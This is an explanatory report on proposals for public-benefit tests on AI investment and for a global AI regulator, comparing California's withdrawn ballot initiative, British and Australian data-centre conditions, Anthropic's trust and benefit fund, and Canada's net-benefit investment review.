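# Public-benefit tests for AI investment and a global AI regulator: the proposals and their precedents

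## Who is calling for a public-benefit test and a global AI body

As companies and their backers spend on artificial intelligence at a scale few industries have matched, governments face two growing demands. The first is for a public-benefit test, a legal requirement to show that an investment will benefit the public before it can go ahead or as a condition of its continuing. The second is for an international body to oversee AI, especially frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

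In most market economies, an investor may fund any lawful business, and a government that wants to stop an investment has to point to some harm. A public-benefit test would move the burden of proof from the state to the investor, who would have to show that the investment benefits the public. A global body raises a different difficulty, because no government can create one alone and none has to join.

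### The demand for proof of benefit

Jim O'Neill, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs Asset Management and former UK treasury minister, has publicly questioned the purpose of AI more than once. In *Jim O'Neill worries that AI's potential to address our biggest challenges is being squandered*, O'Neill (2025) wrote that he had long expected AI to be a net gain, as earlier technologies had been, but that warnings about the speed of development and the cost had shaken that view. Given the sums involved, he asked, "What, exactly, is the purpose?" He used health care as his example. UK health spending has risen from around 5 per cent of GDP in the late 1970s to nearly 12 per cent, and weak productivity in public institutions has held back the whole economy since 2008. He wanted policymakers and industry leaders to draw up an evidence-based plan for AI to raise productivity where it is needed most.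 In November 2026 he asked what the point of AI is unless it raises productivity and real wages and spreads the gains, and he also called global regulation imperative. He proposed no formal public-benefit test in either article.

The clearest attempt to make public benefit a legal duty comes from California. On 1 December 2025 Alexander Oldham filed Initiative 25-0033, a draft state law that citizens could put on the ballot by collecting enough signatures. According to the official summary, California Attorney General's *Initiative 25-0033* (2026), covered companies would have had to "demonstrate their public benefit", assist workers displaced by AI, mitigate the risks of their systems, and get a new commission's approval before substantially expanding their systems' capabilities. Under the process described in California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026), each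 company would have filed a public benefit plan, and seven commissioners would have approved it or sent it back. Fines would have started at 5 per cent of annual gross revenue and could have reached 100 per cent for violations left uncorrected. Executives would have faced penalties of up to $10 million for each knowing violation.

Though severe, the draft covered only large AI developers that were nonprofits or public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. An ordinary company building the same models with the same money would have owed the commission nothing. The duty also fell on the company, not its investors. Oldham's draft needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the November 2026 ballot. The state cleared it for signature collection on 4 February, and it was withdrawn 22 days later, according to Ballotpedia's *California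 Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*. The draft is probably the closest anyone has come to putting a mandatory benefit test for AI into legal language. Explicit calls for a test on all private AI investment, with or without a legal text, are hard to find.

Proposals for the state to help AI firms in return for public benefits are much more common. The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the large technology companies, wants Washington to cut back tax breaks and subsidies for AI firms and data-centre developers. In *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*, it also calls on Congress to attach enforceable conditions to whatever federal money remains, and it repeats this call in *Condition Future Federal Investment in AI on Guarantees for the Public*. Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an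 End?*, proposes a "public-benefit agreement" under which firms with state backing would supply affordable compute (the processing power used to train or run AI models), access for researchers, safety testing and retraining for workers.

The British government has already put such a bargain into practice. Its Data Centre Covenant of 28 October 2026 contains five tests, which Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) lists as energy costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and UK supply chains, and security. A data centre is a building full of computers on which companies train and run AI models, and in Britain the main shortage is electricity to run them. A "strategic" data centre that passes all five tests may qualify for help getting to the front of the queue for grid power. Other data centres are only encouraged to pass. Alexander (2026), in *'Completely lacking in teeth'*, quotes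 the campaigner Kat Jones, who thinks Britain "is rolling out the red carpet" while other countries crack down. Her complaint reflects a weakness in every bargain of this type, since a company that doesn't need the help can ignore the conditions.

Australia may go further. In March 2026 its government published expectations for large data centres, and in July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, proposed making them compulsory. Developers would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, pay their full share of connection costs, and fund the extra water infrastructure they need. *Canberra's Cover Charge* (2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, reported that legislation was due in early 2027. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to a parliamentary inquiry recommends that government not consider proposals that fall short of the expectations,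 and that data-centre operators pay into Australian research, perhaps through a levy. Apart from the levy, these rules mostly concern the resources a data centre uses, so a developer could meet them without answering O'Neill's question about what the models inside are for.

Some politicians would give the public a share of AI wealth without requiring investors to prove a public benefit. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require certain AI companies to hand over a one-time 50 per cent equity stake to a public fund, which would pay out to citizens as it grew. The bill text from his office bases this on the claim that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, so the wealth "must benefit humanity". The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, warns that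 companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

### The money a test would have to catch

"AI investment" covers several kinds of transaction, and a test that suits one may miss another. In a venture round, specialised funds buy shares in a young, unlisted company, usually in several instalments as it grows. *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Warso, 2026) reports that such funds put about $17.5 billion into AI companies in Europe in 2025, up from a little over $10 billion the year before. A regulator reviewing a venture round would find an identifiable investor, a date and a contract.

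The largest sums come from big US technology companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others spent roughly $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, and worldwide AI investment was on course to pass $1 trillion in 2026. When one of these companies pays from its own earnings, no outside investor makes a decision that an official could review.

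FitzGerald (2026) argues in *I've done some sums and concluded many AI investors could lose their shirts* that technology companies' heavy borrowing for AI has pushed up the cost of government debt in the United States and Europe and squeezed other investment, such as housing. Xiao Yuanqi, a senior Chinese financial regulator, made a similar complaint at a Hong Kong summit, saying that the rush of capital into leading technology firms raises borrowing costs for traditional industries (Reuters, *AI investment is becoming overly concentrated, Chinese official says*, The Standard). On this view, the public bears some of the cost of the AI boom even where no taxpayer money goes into it.

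A public-benefit test could also apply to a share listing, in which a company sells its shares to the public on a stock exchange. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised more than $81 billion this way on 19 November 2026, the largest such sale ever. A test at this stage would in practice have to apply to the company, because asking every buyer of a few shares to prove a public benefit would be absurd.

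Much of the money ends up in data centres, whatever route it takes, which helps to explain why Britain and Australia have aimed their rules there. A data centre is hard to conceal and needs land, water, a grid connection and official permission. The Irish economist FitzGerald notes that the chips are the biggest part of the cost and wear out or go out of date within three to six years. He estimates that the AI sector would need revenue worth about 3.5 per cent of US GDP by 2032 to recover that cost, and another 2.5 per cent to pay for interest, energy and labour and to give investors a return. If customers paid for all of this by cutting their payrolls, US employment would fall by more than 10 per cent.

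FitzGerald does not think that will happen, and concludes that many investors could lose their money. If it did happen, the investments would pay off, but more than a tenth of American jobs would be gone. A private return is therefore weak evidence of a public benefit, and people who want a test are asking for some other kind of evidence.

### The demand for a global body

The most prominent call for an international institution came on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a statement backed by 22 political leaders. It asks UN member states to explore a body that could set standards, enable verification (outside checks that a state or company is keeping to an agreement) and convene governments when AI systems cross defined thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier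 AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

People inside the industry have made sharper demands. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent investor in Anthropic, told the BBC in an interview reported on 5 December 2026 that no government had grasped what was coming. Without action, he said, "I expect human extinction in the next few years" (Hindustan Times, *'Extinction in few years'*). He called for a global moratorium on training new AI models. Existing models could stay in use, according to *Jaan Tallinn*, from the Estonian public broadcaster ERR. *Dezvoltarea inteligenței artificiale, un risc pentru supraviețuirea omenirii. Apelul unui investitor Anthropic*, from the Romanian agency Mediafax, reports that he asked in general terms for global rules. None of the three accounts mentions a treaty, a new agency or a benefit test.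 ERR and Mediafax also report the critics' reply that large developers who ask for regulation may be protecting their lead over smaller rivals.

A moratorium or a global rulebook would require states to bind themselves, usually through a treaty, which is a written agreement between states under international law. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, normally by signing it and then ratifying it through their own constitutional procedures. Many treaties let a state leave after giving notice.

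States create an international organisation when an agreement needs permanent staff to run it. The organisation has no territory, police or taxpayers, and no general authority like a parliament's. Its founding document lists what it may do, and its existence alone does not oblige a government to admit inspectors if that government has not agreed to inspections. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) recounts how governments agreed in 1944 to set up the International Civil Aviation Organization, which replaced a patchwork of national rules with a common framework. The UN's scientific panel on AI has a lighter legal basis, a resolution by all 193 member states. Its 40 researchers assess evidence but cannot order a company to do anything.

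A former chief of staff at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, argues in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that states can move fast when they choose to, citing the International Energy Agency, which governments created soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s. But the article also describes how the OECD brokered a global minimum tax of 15 per cent on companies in 2021, and how the effort unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States.

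### Why the demands grew in 2026

On 13 July the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham published an open letter with more than 200 other signatories, over a dozen of them Nobel laureates. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*, reports that they expect AI to bring a transformation possibly larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster, and urge policymakers to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it. That phrase could cover both a public-benefit test and a global body, but it commits the signatories to neither. As of July, the Congressional Research Service had found no evidence that AI was causing widespread disruption to the labour market.

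Voters had a more immediate objection to local data centres. New York State imposed a one-year moratorium on new ones in July, after residents had seen electricity prices rise 68 per cent since 2019, Fat Tail Daily reported. On 3 November, Americans voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026), which cites CNBC's count of 41 such measures in 10 states. Opinion on AI itself has also soured. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly, but ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash at the polls.

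### Why one demand leads to the other

If only one country adopted a strict public-benefit test, an investor who expected to fail it could fund a company elsewhere, and a developer could train its models abroad and sell the service back across the border. Australia's Business Council has already warned that compulsory data-centre standards could push investment offshore. The council speaks for firms that would have to comply, but the California Legislative Analyst's Office, which has no such stake, also thought companies might change their research or investment decisions in response to Oldham's initiative, though it called the outcome uncertain. Investors can also use their mobility before a rule exists. Warso describes a €150 billion pledge for European AI, from firms including Blackstone and KKR, that was explicitly conditional on EU policy.

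If states applied the same test, investors would gain much less by moving their money, which is the argument for pairing a national test with an international agreement. The minimum tax shows how vulnerable such an agreement is when a country with many of the largest companies withdraws. The institution that Stubb and Støre have in mind would set standards for frontier models and check the models, but it would not examine who paid for them or what the public got in return. An investor could therefore still avoid one country's benefit test by moving to another, unless governments also gave the new body that task or settled it in a separate treaty.

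## What a public-benefit test would require

To adopt a public-benefit test, jointly or individually, governments would have to settle who must pass it, what counts as a benefit, when officials apply it, who has to prove what, and who decides the outcome and can impose penalties. Existing laws outside AI with such tests settle these points in very different ways. These choices matter more than the name "public-benefit test", because changing just one of them can produce a different kind of law.

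### Five choices that define the test

The duty to pass the test could fall on the fund that buys shares, the bank that lends, the company that trains the model or the firm that builds the data centre. Each has different information. A data-centre builder can predict its electricity use and local jobs fairly well, but if it rents space to other companies, it may not know what their models will do. A bank knows the borrower's finances and cares mainly about being repaid. The AI company knows the most about the technology, though even it can't list every use of a general-purpose model in advance.

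Some investors already apply a benefit criterion voluntarily. In 2024 the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, two American philanthropic organisations, bought shares in Anthropic with partners at the Nathan Cummings Foundation. In Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024), their leaders explained that they wanted investments that make money while benefiting society, and cited Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. A legal test on investors would have required Amazon, which had put $4 billion into the company, and Google, which had put in $2 billion, to make a similar case to an official, whether or not public benefit had been among their reasons for investing.

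Lower prices, higher wages, better health care, wider access to AI and greater safety could all count as benefits, and one investment can improve some while worsening others. If a company replaces most of its support staff with AI and halves its prices, its customers gain and the dismissed workers lose. The investment would pass a test based on prices but probably fail one based on wages.

The drafters would also have to decide whether any benefit is enough or whether benefits must exceed costs. Suppose a model would save a health service £100 million a year, but its data centre would add £120 million a year to household electricity bills. The investment would meet the first standard but not the second, because it would leave the public £20 million a year worse off. If a rival's model would have saved the health service the same money anyway, the investment's only effect would be the higher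 bills.

Officials who apply the test before an investment is made can still stop a bad one, but they have only forecasts to go on. If they wait a few years, they can see what happened to prices or hospital waiting lists, but the investor will already have spent the money. FitzGerald estimates that AI chips last three to six years, so a review after five years might cover hardware that is about to be scrapped. Oldham's draft law in California instead tied approval to each substantial expansion of a system's capabilities, so the checks would have kept pace with the technology rather than the funding.

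The burden of proof determines who loses when there is too little evidence to decide, and evidence about a new technology is scarce. If officials had to prove harm to workers, the Congressional Research Service's finding of no evidence of widespread disruption would let an investment go ahead. The same finding wouldn't help an investor who had to prove a gain for workers, because an absence of visible harm doesn't show a gain. The standard of proof determines how hard the burden is to meet. If a plausible plan is enough, an investor can pay a consultant to write one, but showing that a benefit is more likely than not requires data or at least a comparable earlier case.

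A public-benefit test would also need someone to decide whether an investment passes. A minister can act quickly and consider any factor, but this also helps lobbyists. An independent commission can build up expertise, but it depends on the industry for much of its information and may come to serve the firms it is meant to regulate, a problem known as regulatory capture. A court needs a precise rule and somebody with the right to sue. The sanction could range from bad publicity to a ban.

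Oldham's draft, with its commission and fines, shows how much depends on each design choice. If the commission had to prove harm, it would become an ordinary regulator. If the penalty were a lost chance of faster grid power instead of a fine, the draft would resemble Britain's Data Centre Covenant, which a company can decline. If the duty fell on outside investors, it would not cover a model that Google or Microsoft paid for out of its own earnings.

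### Safety tests, security reviews and disclosure

A public-benefit test limited to safety would require the developer to show, before releasing a model, that it is unlikely to cause serious harm. California's legislature passed a bill of this type, SB 1047, in 2024. *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) lists outside audits of frontier models, incident reports, safety protocols before deployment and whistleblower protection among the bill's provisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after OpenAI and others lobbied against it.

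A safety test can put the burden of proof on the company, as a public-benefit test would. But a harmless model that did nobody any good would pass a safety test, and a model that helped to cure a disease might fail if it also helped people to make weapons. A safety test also comes after investors have paid for the training. SB 1047 provided for one direct public benefit, a computing cluster called CalCompute for researchers, start-ups and community groups. But CalCompute was to be a public facility, and developers did not have to provide any such benefit to release a model.

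A national-security review considers who might gain control of something or misuse it. It usually takes the form of investment screening, in which a government checks investments, mostly foreign ones, for threats to the country. The investor must provide information, and the government generally needs a security reason to intervene. The process usually doesn't apply to domestic investors, even if their projects are pointless or socially damaging.

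Governments have begun to apply the same reasoning to models. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that in spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Officials seem to have worried that the abilities would reach the wrong hands and that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve both the government and more customers. The White House had no specific legal authority to block the model and no defined threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." Officials do not seem to have worried about whether the public would have gained from wider access to Mythos, and a review of this kind can properly keep a beneficial product from the people it would help.

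A company can comply with a disclosure rule by publishing bad news. In Anthropic's prospectus, the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, roughly 80 of the 261 main pages cover risk factors, and the company has said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026). The share sale still went ahead. Such disclosure protects people who buy the shares, but it gives a resident living beside a data centre at most some useful evidence.

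### The public benefit corporation, and what Anthropic added

The public benefit corporation sounds most like a public-benefit test but requires the least proof. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors of such a company must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Investors do not have to show a benefit before buying in, and no official approves or rejects the company's performance. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, so a worker who loses a job to an AI system has no claim.

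The company also writes its own definition of the benefit. According to the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic's 2021 certificate promised advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Anthropic later changed the wording to "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Almost any AI company whose founders believed in it could use either phrase, and a judge would have little to measure in either case. Willison also notes that a public benefit corporation, unlike a US nonprofit, does not have to file annual public documents with the tax authorities.

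Anthropic's founders evidently thought the basic form too weak, since they added a trust to it. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that stockholders in an ordinary company elect the directors, can remove them and can hold them to their legal duties, and that directors often receive part of their pay in shares. The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. It holds a single "Class T" share that pays no dividend and lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board.

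Through Founder LLC, the seven co-founders hold one "Class F" share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each continuing founder has one vote on how that share's votes are cast. Holders of ordinary Class A shares have the other 49.9 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Outside investors can therefore own most of the company and still lose any general vote on which the founders agree.

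If the trustees thought a planned model would make a lot of money and harm the public, they could not halt its release or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their authority "operates through board composition", according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so they would have to work through the directors. The Trust controls three of the seven seats outright, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have the majority, control three. The Trust nominates the seventh director but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

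So if the board split three to three, the deciding vote would belong to someone the founders could have kept off the board. Consistent with this, Reuters reports in The Standard that Anthropic is using an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

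Once most of the founders have gone, their special share disappears and the board splits into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, which makes it slow for anyone to replace a majority. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from that point, but considers it a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Even if somebody with no attachment to the mission got hold of the Trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions, though they would also still decide what those provisions mean in a given case.

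These arrangements protect the founders' idea of the mission from impatient shareholders. Anthropic warns investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if doing so lowers the share price in the near term. But this protection depends on the founders' judgement, and a public-benefit test would exist so that the public need not rely on that.

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic promised the public a more tangible benefit, a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5 per cent of the company's shares if stockholders approved. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported as expected before the listing. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent increase in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments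 to particular groups as possible uses, with workers displaced by AI as the main example. It rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

The formula leaves open whether each step is half of the baseline value or half of the value at the previous step. On the first reading, a company that tripled in value would pass four steps, and the fund could hold 13 per cent. On the second, it would pass only two, and the fund could hold 9 per cent. Anthropic has said it will publish the thresholds. The additions are at the board's discretion, so it could add nothing even if the thresholds are met.

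The fund would be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic chose this structure over a US charity so that it could switch between forms of giving, but it also means that nobody outside the company has a right to the money. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that the company had not disclosed how it would govern the fund, who would be eligible or when payments would start. Anthropic estimates that the fund, the founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their own equity and a scheme that matches employees' donations would together put roughly a fifth of its shares towards public purposes. Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", which would have given people ownership of them.

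A large gift can do a great deal of good, but it is not evidence that the business behind it does any. Under a public-benefit test, Anthropic or its investors would have to show what Claude does for prices, wages or health. The company also plans to publish a public-benefit report on progress towards its mission. That report could contain such evidence, although the company will choose what to measure.

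### AI Now's study of whether such missions bind

On the day Anthropic's shares went on sale, the AI Now Institute published a study that compares three leading developers with different legal forms. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, looked at whether the form made any difference to what the companies did. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, became a hybrid that capped investors' profits, and is now a public benefit corporation. Anthropic combines that form with its Trust. All three say they exist to benefit humanity, and all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", writes Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*

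She attributes this to the cost of training and running models, which forces every company to keep raising money from investors who expect a return. Anthropic's filings show an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, uses Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure and lax legal guardrails slowly destroy a company's social mission. Its example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. The board had the legal power to do so, but OpenAI's irreplaceable workforce and Microsoft, its main investor and supplier, soon got him reinstated.

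The comparison can't rule out that Anthropic's structure has prevented something worse, because it covers only three companies, which differ in much besides their legal form. Nobody has yet seen that structure under real strain. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, says the test will come when public benefit becomes costly. The study still makes it hard to treat a company's legal form as proof of benefit, since an ordinary corporation and two with special legal forms seem to have yielded to the same pressure.

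Lévesque looks to the stock market for enforcement. Her abstract, *Coming Soon* (2026), predicts that a listing will weaken a company's incentive to put its mission above profit, but will also open new avenues for shareholder activism and subject the company to stricter accountability under securities law. Campaigners could buy shares and put proposals to a vote. Investors might have a legal claim if a company told the market that it put safety first and then didn't.

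Both routes look limited at Anthropic. The founders' 50.1 per cent extends to shareholder proposals generally, so a proposal they oppose would fail even if every public investor backed it. It could still embarrass the company, which is sometimes activists' only aim. Lawsuits are also becoming harder. According to the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, now allows companies to force shareholders' claims into private arbitration and is preparing to reduce what companies must disclose. Shareholders suing under securities law also have to claim that the company misled investors, so a company that openly announced it was dropping its public mission would be safe from that claim even if it then harmed the public.

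### Taking a share of the profits

Several politicians and companies would give the public part of the money without first judging whether there is a public benefit. Under Sanders's bill of June 2026, the most drastic version, every company covered would owe 50 per cent of its shares, whether its models cured diseases or spread fraud online. The British magazine Prospect says the state might be taking a share in "wildly expensive businesses that are spending billions to collect millions."

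Even a large stake in a company yields little per person when a whole country shares it. Half of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $750 billion, or about $2,200 for each US resident. If a fund paid out 4 per cent of that a year, each person would get less than $90. Alaska's Permanent Fund, built from oil and mining revenues, pays each resident around $1,000 a year, and matching that would take half-stakes in eleven or twelve companies of that size. Norway's oil fund holds more than $390,000 per citizen, but Norway has far fewer citizens than the US. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so replacing even 1 per cent of their pay would cost about $120 billion a year, four times the fund's annual payout.

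OpenAI's version is milder. Altman has proposed giving 5 per cent of the company to a US sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, and suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same. An earlier 13-page OpenAI paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", published in April 2026, includes ideas such as public wealth funds, job benefits that workers keep when they change employers, and faster expansion of the electricity grid. To support research on such proposals, the company offered up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, which is very little for a company that could be worth more than $1 trillion.

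Paul Nemitz, a longtime writer on technology and democracy, regards OpenAI's paper as reputation management. In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* (2026), he contrasts the paper's calls for auditing and incident reporting with OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, which would have required both. Salvaggio makes the same comparison but allows that OpenAI may have objected to a single state making the rules, or to the details, more than to the goals. Both critics' evidence bears on whether OpenAI would accept a law that made it pay, not on whether a wealth fund is a good idea.

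Prospect's more serious objection is that a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would want those companies to succeed and would hesitate to regulate them. Prospect suggests that Altman may see 5 per cent as a low price for that protection. Norway has kept issuing licences for Arctic oil and gas projects, although it has made progress on the environment in other ways.

S. Yash Kalash proposes safeguards against this problem in an article for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The state would hold small stakes in a separate fund with limited voting rights, with firewalls meant to stop politicians from using the shares to influence AI systems or regulators' decisions. It would refuse to bail out unprofitable firms, and companies it part-owned would still have to follow competition law, liability and safety rules. These measures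 would stop a minister from using the state's votes to run a company. They would do less about the temptation Prospect describes, because Kalash wants the returns to pay for public compute, worker retraining, schools and infrastructure, and a government that relies on dividends for such spending will want the dividends to continue.

### Conditions on public money

Kalash would pair the shareholding with his public-benefit agreement, which, unlike a shareholding, requires a company to give the public something specific in return for state support. The agreement doesn't test whether the investment should happen, and it doesn't apply to companies that take no support.

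Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, gives a broader reason for governments to set terms. In *Fight to reclaim AI for the public good*, published in Gulf News after the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, she argued that governments should focus on shaping AI markets instead of waiting to regulate or tax the sector afterward. Her argument depends on the difference between creating value and extracting it. A company creates value when it makes something people are better off having. It extracts value when it uses its control over something others need to take a larger share of what already exists. Economists call that income a rent.

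Her examples are Facebook and Google, which she argues came to collect "attention rents" by filling people's feeds with advertisements and addictive recommendations. She fears that AI will go the same way, because even if a model cost nothing to build, its developer would have to run it on the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Developers also conceal where their training data comes from, what guardrails their models have and what harm their products later do. The gatekeepers are already in place by the time a tax authority or a regulator catches up.

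Mazzucato wants governments to create "incentives and conditions to steer markets" towards the outcomes a society wants, and to build a decentralised system of innovation. She insists this is not top-down management, and she treats the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models matched stronger rivals with far less computing power, as a sign that other paths exist. The essay does not spell out the conditions. Its most useful idea for a public-benefit test is about what to count. An AI product that raises a platform's profits by keeping people scrolling would add to GDP but could still fail the test on her account.

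Sandra Wachter, a scholar of technology regulation, takes a similar view and proposes something closer to a procedure. Computer Weekly's *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment* proposes that whenever policymakers decide whether to grant or extend a subsidy to the AI industry, they should require the company to predict measurable benefits for public happiness and then hold it to the prediction. Wachter chose happiness and wellbeing because GDP alone is a poor measure of social progress, as the Nobel laureates Joseph Stiglitz and Amartya Sen have long argued. The company bears the burden of proof, and officials check both the forecast and the result. She does not name a sanction, though the power to refuse an extension implies one.

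How many companies the requirement would cover depends on the definition of a subsidy, and Wachter's is broad. She includes tax breaks, direct funding, privileged access to public land, water, electricity and data, and the weakening of data-protection, labour, environmental and copyright law, which she calls a regulatory subsidy. Her definition could require almost every AI company operating in Europe to account to the public for what it gives back, which would make a condition on subsidies very close to a general public-benefit test. A definition limited to cash grants would exclude most of the AI industry.

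## Laws that already make investors or builders show a benefit

Wachter's condition would apply to companies that take subsidies. Several older laws, written for mines, farms, pipelines, hospitals and medicines, make investors, builders and manufacturers prove a benefit even if they ask for no public money. These laws have been used for decades, so there is a record of how often officials refuse, what applicants promise and, in two cases, what economists think the rule costs.

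### Canada's net-benefit test

A 1973 Canadian law required foreign buyers to prove "a significant benefit to Canada". According to *Foreign Direct Investment and the National Interest* (Assaf and McGillis, 2013), the government never rejected an acquisition under that law, but reviews were often onerous and approval came with strict conditions. In 1985 the Investment Canada Act lowered the standard to "net benefit", partly to show that Canada welcomed foreign investment.

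The rule now applies to a foreign company that directly buys control of a large Canadian business. For 2026, "large" means an enterprise value of at least C$2.179 billion if a private buyer comes from a country that has a trade agreement with Canada, and C$1.452 billion if it comes from another member of the World Trade Organization, according to Fasken's *Government Of Canada Raises Net Benefit Review Thresholds For 2026* (2026). The asset threshold is C$578 million for state-owned buyers and C$5 million for cultural businesses. Canadian buyers are exempt, and a foreign company that starts a new business in Canada only has to notify officials.

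Section 20 of the Government of Canada's *Investment Canada Act* (1985) lists six factors for the minister to consider where relevant:

- the effect on economic activity in Canada, including jobs, resource processing, exports and the use of Canadian parts and services;
- how far Canadians take part in the business and its industry;
- the effect on productivity, efficiency, technology, innovation and product variety, including, since 2024, on intellectual property that the government helped to fund;
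- the effect on competition;
- the fit with national and provincial industrial, economic and cultural policies, including, since 2024, the use and protection of Canadians' personal information;
- the contribution to Canada's ability to compete in world markets.

The Act doesn't say how much weight each factor gets or how much benefit is enough. The industry minister decides, or the heritage minister for cultural businesses, and can consider public information, the views of provinces and whatever the buyer offers. Assaf and McGillis describe the test as a comparison with the business's existing performance under Canadian control, so a buyer who promises to keep everything as it is has not obviously shown a benefit.

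Canadian officials apply the test mostly by negotiating with buyers, who typically sign binding undertakings to keep a head office in Canada, spend set amounts or maintain jobs, usually for three to five years. Officials normally check after 18 months and excuse failures that the buyer couldn't control. The foreign mining companies Vale, Xstrata and Rio Tinto all made large job cuts in 2009 after buying Canadian rivals. The department reportedly chose not to pursue them, and because the undertakings were secret, outsiders can't tell which promises, if any, the companies broke.

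The government was tougher on US Steel, which had bought the steelmaker Stelco in 2007, then moved production to the United States and laid off many of its Canadian workers. US Steel blamed the financial crisis, but the minister rejected that explanation and took the company to court, the first such case under the Act. The two sides settled when US Steel agreed to stronger undertakings.

In December 2025, Canada approved a planned merger between the Canadian miner Teck and Anglo American, a case that shows how hard it is to value such promises. The companies committed to spend at least C$4.5 billion in Canada over five years, but Teck had already approved about half of that, including a C$2.4 billion mine extension, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Teck-Anglo American deal wins Ottawa's approval after promising billions in spending* (2025). The industry minister, Mélanie Joly, had said the original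 terms were not good enough. She then approved the deal with few further concessions, although the commitments became legally binding and the merged company must keep its headquarters in Canada.

Ministers very rarely refuse an application outright. By 2013 they had approved more than 1,600 and rejected two outside the cultural sector. *Investment Canada Act*, a 2026 guide by the law firm Davies, still counts two. But according to openparliament.ca, the industry official Paul Halucha told MPs that there had been one formal rejection, because the minister's decision on the mining company BHP Billiton was only a notice that gave it 30 days to respond.

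BHP had offered C$38 billion for Potash Corporation of Saskatchewan, a fertiliser producer in a province with almost half of the world's proven potash reserves. On 3 November 2010 the industry minister, Tony Clement, announced that the takeover was unlikely to be of net benefit. He thought it failed on three of the six factors, according to Mondaq's *Investment Canada Says No to BHP Billiton Takeover of PotashCorp*. He told reporters that it would not raise economic activity, improve productivity and innovation, or help Canada compete abroad, and that BHP lacked experience in potash. BHP withdrew on 14 November (Industry Canada, 2010), so the notice never became a final decision and Clement never had to publish the full reasons that the law requires for one.

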